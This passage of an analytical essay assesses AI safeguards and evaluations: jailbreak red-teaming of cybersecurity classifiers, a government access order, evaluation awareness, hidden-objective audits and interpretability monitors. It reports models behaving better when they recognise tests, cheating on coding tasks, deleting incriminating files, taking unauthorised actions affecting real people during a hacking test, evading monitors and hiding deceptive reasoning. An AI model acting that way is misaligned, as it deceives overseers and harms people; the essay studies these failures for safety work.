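If b is 1 per cent, the rate is 9.6 per cent, hardly more than with Opus 4.8, and if b is 10 per cent, it is 16.8 per cent. For an attacker whose method always works, it is the full 88.4 per cent. So the classifiers' average performance matters less than whether anyone finds a reliable way around them.

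### Whether Anthropic overstated the danger

If Mythos Preview was less dangerous than Anthropic thought, the restriction kept a useful model from the public for nine weeks with little gain in safety. Sceptics had a reasonable case, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cybersecurity tests and had been released without causing a catastrophe.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published two days after Fable 5's release, reviewed the public evidence and treated writing attacks and finding flaws as separate abilities. Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks of writing attacks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some comparisons that made the two models look equal had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview,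 and others had used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on using them. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the tools the project already had. Curl is a hard test, though, because earlier tools had already removed the easier flaws.

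Epoch concluded that the capabilities were not just hype, and that wide access to them would probably force software makers to repair flaws much faster. This supports the April restriction, mostly because the model could turn a flaw into an attack. Letting the public use the model to look for flaws but not to write attacks might have protected people nearly as well, but Anthropic didn't yet have a classifier that could reliably tell the two apart.

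### How testers measured the safeguards

Before launch, Anthropic and several outside groups tried to break the cybersecurity classifiers. They mainly looked for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that unlocks most or all of the blocked tasks at once. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete without such classifiers, so failure to complete one would normally mean that the safeguards had worked, not that the task was too hard.

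| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 1,000 hours | No universal bypass, two for single tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No bypass |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Partial bypass |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two efforts of about five days | No universal bypass, several for single tasks |
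| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No bypass |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 |

Anthropic's announcement highlighted more than 1,000 hours of bug-bounty testing that found no universal jailbreak. The system card acknowledges that most of this testing used a stand-in, Opus 4.8, which had the same classifier but a different internal detector. It also acknowledges that participants couldn't automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, though a real attacker could do both.

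The British institute made more progress in a few days than the public participants did in 1,000 hours. It obtained answers to single harmful questions within hours, and after about two more days it could sometimes get Fable 5 through several steps of an attack, but it could not reliably get a complete one. The institute described its results as interim and warned against using the time it took as a measure of the safeguards' strength. It was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

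Another outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's single harmful requests, even with 30 publicly known bypass methods. Both results can be correct, because a test with known methods measures protection against people who copy existing attacks, while the institute's specialists were inventing new ones.

### What a failed search can establish

Some simple mathematics shows how much a search without a universal jailbreak can prove. Suppose that people find such methods at a constant average rate per hour of effort. If the rate is r, the chance that h hours produce none is:

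P(none) = e^(−r × h)

The search found nothing in 1,000 hours, which is strong evidence against a rate as high as one success per 100 hours, because at that rate it would almost certainly have found at least one. Even at one per 333 hours, the chance of finding nothing would be only 5 per cent. But at one per 10,000 hours, that chance would be about 90 per cent. At that same rate, if 2,000 people each spent ten hours attacking the released model, there would be an 86 per cent chance that at least one of them succeeded.

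So a clean search before launch doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak soon after. Some hours of effort are also far more productive than others, as the British results show, and 1,000 hours in which people repeat the same few ideas provide much less evidence than the formula assumes. The search did establish that breaking the safeguards takes more effort than most casual attackers would spend.

Anthropic thought that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. It aimed instead to make them so slow and expensive to find that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them widely. It expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. To help it notice attacks, it began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, which some business customers disliked.

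On that plan, the speed of repair matters as much as the strength of the classifiers. If attackers find a new universal jailbreak every 30 days and Anthropic takes three days to fix each one, the attackers have a working method 10 per cent of the time. If Anthropic takes half a day, that falls to less than 2 per cent. The tests before launch measured how hard the safeguards were to break, but not how quickly Anthropic could repair them.

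### The June order

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government used its export control powers to bar foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that other companies could face a similar problem, because their foreign staff may use a controlled model indirectly through internal tools.

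The government cited national security as its reason. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company later said the order followed a report in which Amazon researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards.

Anthropic disagreed with the order on three counts:

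- The abilities in the report were already widely available from other models.
- If a narrow bypass were enough reason to recall a model, no leading developer could release a new one.
- The government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

The government has put much less on record. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote afterwards that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. That gives the government's general aim, but not how much risk it thought the bypass added.

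Anthropic's second objection seems right. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the British institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a more serious failure than anything reported for Fable 5. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and officials who had just learned of a bypass had good reason to check the company's claim before accepting it. They could have done so without first cutting off every foreign user, but the model would then have stayed available while they checked, even if the bypass turned out to be serious.

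### The return of the model

On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that the company had trained, which blocked the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. Anthropic had also tested other models on the tasks in the Amazon report. Several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack.

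Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* attributes the end of the restriction to both tighter safeguards and expanded government access.

Mitigation and measurement may both have contributed to the return. The new classifier made the system somewhat safer. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, had examined both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that good, the government had probably overestimated the risk, and its own tests corrected the estimate. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much the classifier, the tests and the promises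 each contributed.

### A scale for grading bypasses

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of any agreed way to describe how serious a bypass is. In July it published a draft scale, written with other companies in Glasswing, that runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic bases the grade on four scores:

- How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
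- How many different kinds of attack it works for
- How little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- How easily someone could discover or obtain it

The sum of the scores sets a minimum grade. Reviewers may raise the grade, for instance if nobody can fix the bypass soon, but they may not lower it. This is a sensible way to guard against a developer that wants a reassuring grade, although the developer may still influence the scores.

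If the first score is zero, the grade is zero whatever the others are. The finding behind the export order would presumably get a zero under this rule, since Anthropic says other models could do the same work. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover the flaw then would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner can detect the flaw.

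This makes sense for deciding which bypass to repair first, but it is a poor measure of total risk. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models with equally weak safeguards. A bypass of either model gives attackers nothing they couldn't get from the other, so both bypasses score zero, even though attackers are much better off than if neither company had released its model. The baseline also rises as the models on the market improve, so a bypass that would count as critical this year could count as harmless next year, even if it is just as useful to an attacker.

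### More precise classifiers and wider use

Anthropic spent the following months narrowing the safety margin. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reported that a retrained classifier cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Most of the gain went to people with medical or school questions, and professional research in fields such as virology stayed blocked.

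A company can make a classifier less restrictive by improving how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones, or by loosening the standard for what it blocks. Better accuracy can reduce false alarms without letting more harmful requests through, while a looser standard usually lets more through. Anthropic mainly described better accuracy for its biology classifier, and said it had checked that the new version still generally caught dangerous content.

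In cybersecurity it did both. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that users of the company's programming tool would see about 60 per cent fewer interruptions, partly because the new model was now allowed to look for flaws in software, though not to write attacks on them. Anthropic thus relaxed the rule for finding flaws, where Epoch had found the least clear advance, and kept it for writing attacks, where the advance was large. The new model was also more capable than Fable 5, and neither Anthropic nor its outside testers had found a bypass of critical severity.

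### What the safeguards led to

Anthropic said in its August post that waiting for better biology safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. In the launch announcement, it said it wanted to release Fable as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the cybersecurity safeguards. The safeguards and the release were parts of one project, so in this case there is little doubt that mitigation led to wider deployment.

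The effect on total risk is harder to determine. Releasing Fable 5 was clearly much safer than releasing Mythos 5 to everyone would have been, but Anthropic wasn't going to do that, so the fairer comparison is with continued access for partners only. Suppose a public release without safeguards would carry 100 units of misuse risk and the partner programme carries 1. If the safeguards stop 95 per cent of the misuse, the public release adds 5 units and the total rises from 1 to 6, even though the safeguards work very well. To keep the total below 2, they would have to stop more than 99 per cent.

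Nobody has published the real figures, but Anthropic's ratings suggest a small increase in risk. Anthropic claimed that the safeguards made Fable 5's risk comparable to that of models already in use, but releasing it still adds one more such model. Its system card rates the risk of new kinds of chemical or biological weapons as low but higher than for any previous model. Part of that rating reflects the chance that a hostile state might steal the model without its classifiers, which doesn't depend on the release. The system card also notes that public release gives a misaligned model new ways to do harm, though it rates this risk as very low.

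The release could also reduce some risks. An attacker who switches from a less protected model to Fable 5 may get less help than before, and programmers who use Fable 5 may write safer software. These effects are probably too small to cancel the added risk, because an attacker can keep using the less protected model. On balance, the release probably raised total risk slightly compared with keeping the model restricted, which in Trammell's terms would be more than full compensation.

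In return, the public got a much better model about as soon as Anthropic knew how to offer it. Fable 5 performed as well as Mythos 5 in sessions where the classifiers never intervened. It cost $10 per million input tokens, compared with $25 for Mythos Preview, and hundreds of millions of people had access to it. Whether these benefits justified a small and unmeasured increase in the chance of a disaster depends mostly on the size of that increase.

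The benefits were also uneven. Anthropic said in its announcement that Mythos 5 had designed promising drug candidates for 9 of 14 protein targets, but a biologist who asked Fable 5 for the same help in June would have got an answer from Opus 4.8 instead.

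## Alignment tests, interpretability and models that recognise an evaluation

The classifiers on Fable 5 guard against people who misuse the model. A model can also do harm that nobody requested, such as deleting records that would expose its own mistake. To estimate that risk, developers run *alignment tests*, in which they put the model in invented situations where it could misbehave and count how often it does. A language model may recognise a test and behave better because of it. The reactor engineers never faced this problem, because water flows through a pipe at the same rate whether or not anyone measures it.

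Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a cleaner mode. An AI developer can accidentally create a model that also behaves differently when tested. Researchers call a model's recognition of a test *evaluation awareness*. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that a test can mislead if the model acts as if it were reasoning about the test, whatever is going on inside it.

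### Why more tests don't correct the error

Suppose a model would misbehave in 8 per cent of real situations of some kind. It recognises 80 per cent of the tests for this behaviour and never misbehaves in a test it recognises. The tests will then show misbehaviour in 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 per cent of cases. If a is the share of tests that the model recognises, then:

actual rate ÷ measured rate = 1 ÷ (1 − a)

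Here the ratio is 5, so a developer that trusts the tests and expands its deployment to a fixed limit would run five times the risk it meant to accept.

Running more tests only makes the developer more confident in the wrong rate. With 100 tests, chance would shift the measured 1.6 per cent by about 1.3 percentage points either way, and with 10,000 tests by about 0.13. The 6.4-point gap between the measured and actual rates stays the same.

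In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, a company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant. The company thinks the assistant is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and a flawed one would write insecure code in 1 per cent of tasks. If a flawed assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use, 1,000 clean results reduce the odds of a flaw to less than 1 in 20,000. The table extends the example to an assistant that writes secure code whenever it recognises a test.

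| Share of tests a flawed assistant recognises | Chance that it passes all 1,000 | Probability of a flaw after 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 37% | 27% |
| 99% | 90% | 48% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

If the assistant recognises 90 per cent of the 1,000 tests, they provide about as much evidence as 100 unrecognised ones. They provide no evidence if it recognises all of them, because a flawed assistant and a sound one would give identical results.

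### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic examined this problem in detail before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an automated auditor, an AI system that played out hundreds of invented scenarios with the model. In about 13 per cent of the transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 remarked that the situation looked like a test or refused to go along with the scenario for that reason.

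Two outside testers saw the same trend. In scenarios run by the British AI Security Institute, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned without prompting that it might be in a test 16.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deception by AI models, found unambiguous references to being tested in 58 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for Opus 4.1. But when the institute asked the models directly to tell tests from real use, Sonnet 4.5 did no better than the older ones. It may therefore be more likely to mention tests without being better at recognising them.

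Its behaviour had also improved greatly. Anthropic ran about 52,000 prompts that tempted the model to commit acts such as blackmail or sabotage, and it acted deceptively in two. Apollo found no strategic deception, compared with rates of up to 12 per cent in other models, but couldn't rule out that this was partly because the model recognised the tests.

Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test corrects the results only if the model always mentions its suspicion. To check whether it does, Anthropic's researchers picked 14 patterns of the model's internal activity that seemed related to recognising a test. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into components with recognisable meanings, such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from comparing the model's activity on contrasting sentences, such as one introducing a fictional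 scenario and one introducing a real scenario. The researchers then suppressed these patterns and ran the tests again.

| Test | Runs in which the model mentioned a test | Harmful actions, unmodified model | Harmful actions, patterns suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations, 100 prompts | over 80% | 0 | 0 to 5% for most patterns, 8–9% at most |
| Sabotage of research, 50 prompts | 100% | 0 | up to a few per cent |
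| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

Suppressing ten unrelated patterns with the same strength produced no harmful actions, which is good evidence that the increase wasn't just due to disturbing the model. Chance is also unlikely to explain the largest increase, because a result of 0 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, well below 8 or 9.

In one example, the unmodified model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. With one of the patterns suppressed, it deleted them. So an unspoken suspicion that it was being tested may have influenced the original refusal, and discarding only the runs where the model voiced that suspicion would have left the estimate too low.

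The scenarios were deliberately extreme, and nobody uses Sonnet 4.5 with parts of its activity suppressed, so the 8–9 per cent doesn't estimate how often the model misbehaved in real use. Suppression may also have weakened the model's reasoning or its attention to ethics, as well as its suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic thought this explanation less likely but couldn't exclude it.

How much of the improvement over Sonnet 4 was real depends on the test. Sonnet 4 took harmful actions in about 11 per cent of the invented temptations and Sonnet 4.5 in none, but in the worst case, recognition of the test could account for most of that fall. In the sabotage tests, Sonnet 4's rate was over 40 per cent and Sonnet 4.5's stayed at a few per cent even with suppression, so most of that improvement remained.

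Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained some but not all of the improvement, and the evidence supports this. A monitor that checked about a tenth of the model's actions during programming work by Anthropic's staff found no more concerning behaviour than with earlier models. An earlier version from the same training run also reacted more strongly to suppression than the final version did, so the later training seems to have improved behaviour in ways that didn't depend on recognising tests.

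### The 2026 system cards

Anthropic continued to measure evaluation awareness in 2026 but changed its method. The 13 per cent figure for Sonnet 4.5 was based on what the model wrote. Later figures use evidence from the model's internal activity, so they include awareness that the model didn't express in writing. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *Section 4a*, an online summary of its system card.

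| Model | What Anthropic counted | Share of audit transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The model mentioned a test or refused because of one | about 13% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal signs that the model considered a test possible | about 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Internal signs that recognition shaped a choice | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | The same | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The same | 36% |
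| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same | 43% |

Only the last four figures are directly comparable. For these, one AI system examines the internal evidence from each transcript and a second scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the evidence connects the model's recognition of an evaluation to something the model did.

These scores don't show whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. cheema (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the Mythos 5.2 card offers almost no estimate of either. Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but that the effect on its behaviour was modest so far.

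The size of the error depends heavily on the missing estimate. Suppose recognition prevents all misbehaviour in the 43 per cent of tests where models recognise the evaluation. If the remaining 57 per cent are typical of the whole, the actual rate is 1 ÷ 0.57, or about 1.75, times the measured one. But models tend to recognise the most contrived scenarios, which are often the ones most likely to prompt misbehaviour. If nine tenths of the misbehaviour would have occurred in the recognised tests, the actual rate is ten times the measured one.

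A small outside experiment suggests that the effect is no longer modest in at least one setting. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested models in a programming environment built to offer an easy way to cheat, with and without a line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of its behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57 and 53 per cent.

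The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. A model may also take such a line as a hint about what the user cares about, which is different from recognising a disguised test. Still, Fable 5.2 cheated on the original tasks much less often than its predecessor, and a developer that tested it only with the line would have measured about a fifth of the cheating rate found without the line.

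The same question came up after a more serious incident, which the AI Security Institute reported in August 2026. Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions while taking a hacking test. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that Fable 5 has. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

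XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The two explanations are better training, which would mean the actual risk fell, and the newer models recognising the evaluation, which would mean only the estimate fell.

Before the incident, Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 better behaved than all but two of its earlier models, though it warned that the model sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goal. Incidents like this one led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating to "low" in August, and it kept that rating in September for Mythos 5.1. The evaluations were meant to measure hacking ability, but they also revealed a problem with the model's conduct.

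The rating stayed the same in November, although recognition had reached 43 per cent by then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed that "low" was still right. Under a rule with a safety margin, such as the EU Code's, a rise in recognition would be a reason to widen the margin even if the measured behaviour didn't change.

### A search for a planted objective

If behaviour in tests is an unreliable guide, auditors can look for the causes of behaviour instead. Testing whether they would find a hidden problem requires a model known to have one. Anthropic ran such a test in 2025. One group of researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting errors in the automated scoring system used in its training. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective or how the first group had instilled it.

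Three of the four teams found the objective. They could prompt the model and examine its internal activity and training data, and they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and prompts designed to bring out odd behaviour. The fourth team could only prompt the model and did not find the objective. Many outside testers of commercial models have access more like the fourth team's.

The result is encouraging, but it covers one model with one planted flaw. Access to the training data helped a great deal because the first group had put documents about the scoring errors there. An objective that arose by accident might not leave such an obvious trace. Because every team investigated a model with a hidden objective, the exercise couldn't measure how often auditors would raise a false alarm about a model without one.

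Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, later trained one language model to describe another model's internal activity in words, and a second to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. An accurate reconstruction means the description must have captured something about the original activity. AI agents with this tool were better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model than agents without it, and could succeed without seeing that model's training data.

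Anthropic used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model took a situation for a test without saying so. The tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful or readable descriptions, so a fluent description can still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings about Opus 4.6 with other methods.

### An audit that finds nothing

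Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has a harmful hidden objective. An audit would detect such an objective 75 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. The audit finds nothing. A flawed model would give this result 25 per cent of the time and a sound one always would, so the remaining probability is:

(0.10 × 0.25) ÷ (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90) = 2.7 per cent

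If the audit's true detection rate is only 30 per cent, the same clean result leaves:

(0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) = 7.2 per cent

Suppose the developer will release the model only if this probability is at most 5 per cent. A clean result from the first audit should change its decision from withholding the model to releasing it, but a clean result from the second should not. If the developer mistakes the second audit for the first, it will break its own rule after a clean result and release a model whose probability of a flaw is nearly three times its estimate.

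Four attempts are very few to justify the 75 per cent, even though three of the four teams succeeded. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 19 to 99 per cent, which would leave a risk of anywhere from 8.2 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. Even this calculation is generous, because it treats the teams as four equal tries when the one that failed had much less access. A company whose auditors can only send prompts can't assume the success rate of teams that could examine everything.

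False alarms barely change what a clean result means. If the 75 per cent audit also flagged 5 per cent of sound models, the probability of a flaw after a clean result would be 2.8 per cent instead of 2.7. False alarms matter much more when the audit finds something, because a finding then raises the probability of a flaw to 62.5 per cent instead of proving it. That is still plenty of reason to hold the model back and investigate.

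A clean audit should influence a decision, but only as far as its detection rate on known flaws justifies, and only if those flaws resemble the one the developer fears. A second clean audit helps if it would miss flaws for different reasons than the first. Two independent audits with 75 per cent detection would leave a 0.7 per cent chance of a flaw, while a repeat that always misses the same flaws would leave 2.7 per cent. The value of independent checks is probably the best argument for using interpretability in an audit. A model that recognises a test may give the same reassuring answers to every tester who can only talk to it, but its internal activity may still show that it recognised the test.

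### Capability tests and lower bounds

Capability tests have a related weakness. Completing a task shows that a model has the ability, but a model may fail only because the testers didn't find the right way to ask. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests therefore give a lower bound on capability but can't give an upper bound.

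Their best example is a test of exploiting a common type of software flaw. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo initially succeeded in 5 per cent of cases. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it succeeded in 71 per cent of cases at the first attempt and in all of them with several attempts. A developer that had treated the 5 per cent as an upper bound would have underestimated the model's success rate by a factor of 20.

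Barnett and Thiergart are less pessimistic about misuse than about misalignment. To judge misuse, testers only have to find more of a model's abilities than attackers would. This is possible in principle if testers have better access, such as a version of the model without safety training. That standard isn't enough for misalignment, because a misaligned model might use abilities that nobody has found. For the same reason, tests that tempt a model to misbehave can prove that it is misaligned but not that it is aligned.

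The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by about 30 governments, warned that a model's performance in pre-release tests doesn't reliably predict how it behaves in use, and that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

A later test supports the argument about upper bounds. In June 2026, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model METR had tested before could solve, and METR concluded that the tasks couldn't provide an upper bound, which would have required harder ones.

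METR's later reviews relied much more on information from the developer. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) drew mainly on 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview, all supplied by Anthropic, and added a few tests of its own. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied mostly on one task, a contest in training a small language model, and on another questionnaire and interview. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain. Anthropic could review and edit both summaries before METR signed off on them.

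So outsiders still get something like an upper bound, but they get it by asking the people who work with the model every day. Those people probably know more than any test can show, but they work for the company that wants to release the model. JPMorgan's trading unit and the German banks had the same conflict of interest.

Barnett and Thiergart limited their claim to methods that measure capability from observed behaviour, so it applies only partly to interpretability. Interpretability has already revealed models recognising an evaluation when their behaviour alone didn't show it, but it hasn't yet produced an upper bound on what a model can do.

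### Measurement and mitigation with the same tool

A tool that reads a model's internal activity can affect risk in three ways:

- Before release, auditors can use it to correct an estimate, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. This is measurement.
- After release, a monitor can use it to notice trouble and trigger a block or a human review. This is mitigation.
- During development, engineers can use it to find the cause of a bad behaviour and train the model differently. This is also mitigation.

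Under a fixed threshold, the developer can justify wider deployment by using a monitor to reduce risk, but not by removing a flaw that its risk estimate had missed.

Monitoring also needs a low rate of false alarms. Anthropic tested this by instructing Sonnet 4.5 to carry out a harmful task alongside an ordinary one while another AI model monitored it. The monitor wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of harmless transcripts. Sonnet 4.5 completed both tasks without triggering an alarm in 1.5 per cent of attempts when the monitor could read its written reasoning, and in 43 per cent when the monitor couldn't. Even a 1 per cent rate would produce 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless sessions, so a developer needs a second check before people review them.

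The written reasoning that made this monitor effective may become less useful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls monitoring such reasoning a valuable but fragile opportunity and advises developers to consider how their choices affect it. By December 2026, Lindsey (2026) had reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. The British AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

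### Training against a detector

When a detector finds bad behaviour, a developer naturally wants to train the model until the detector stops finding it, but this can make the detector a less reliable measure. Training rewards any change that stops the detection, whether the model loses the behaviour or keeps it and loses only the sign that the detector relies on.

Suppose a model takes 100 harmful actions in a large set of tests and a detector flags 75 of them. The developer then trains the model until the detector flags none. In 50 of the 75 flagged cases, the training removes the harmful behaviour, but in the other 25 it removes only the sign that the detector responds to. The model still takes 50 harmful actions, these 25 and the 25 that the detector missed originally. The training has halved the actual risk, but a developer that still assumes 75 per cent detection will conclude that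 no harmful actions remain.

Kovařík and colleagues cite an experiment in which OpenAI penalised a model for written reasoning that revealed deception. The model eventually stopped showing signs of deception in its reasoning but continued to behave badly.

Sonnet 4.5 may be a milder case. Anthropic suspected that the model had become more aware of tests because its safety training covered more situations that resembled them. The 100 invented temptations were very similar to scenarios used in training, so the same training could have taught the model both to behave well and to recognise the test. Internal activity linked to fake or suspicious content grew stronger during training, but activity linked to harmful AI characters weakened, which suggests that the good behaviour was at least partly real.

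Developers can protect a measure by keeping it out of training, much as Hu and Tang scored their systems on questions they had not used in the selection. This protection weakens with repeated use. If a reserved detector finds a problem, the developer will want to retrain the model and check it again with the same detector. After several rounds, the developer has selected a model that passes that detector, even though the detector was never used directly in training. Developers who use interpretability for both measurement and mitigation therefore need more than one tool, and need to keep each tool to its own purpose.

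Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more of its effort into uses that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. For years it mainly sought a full account of how a model works, which has proved difficult. Lindsey gives several reasons for the change, including the recent incidents, whose causes often depended on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team has made the most progress on tools that translate internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them on its deployed models. The team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
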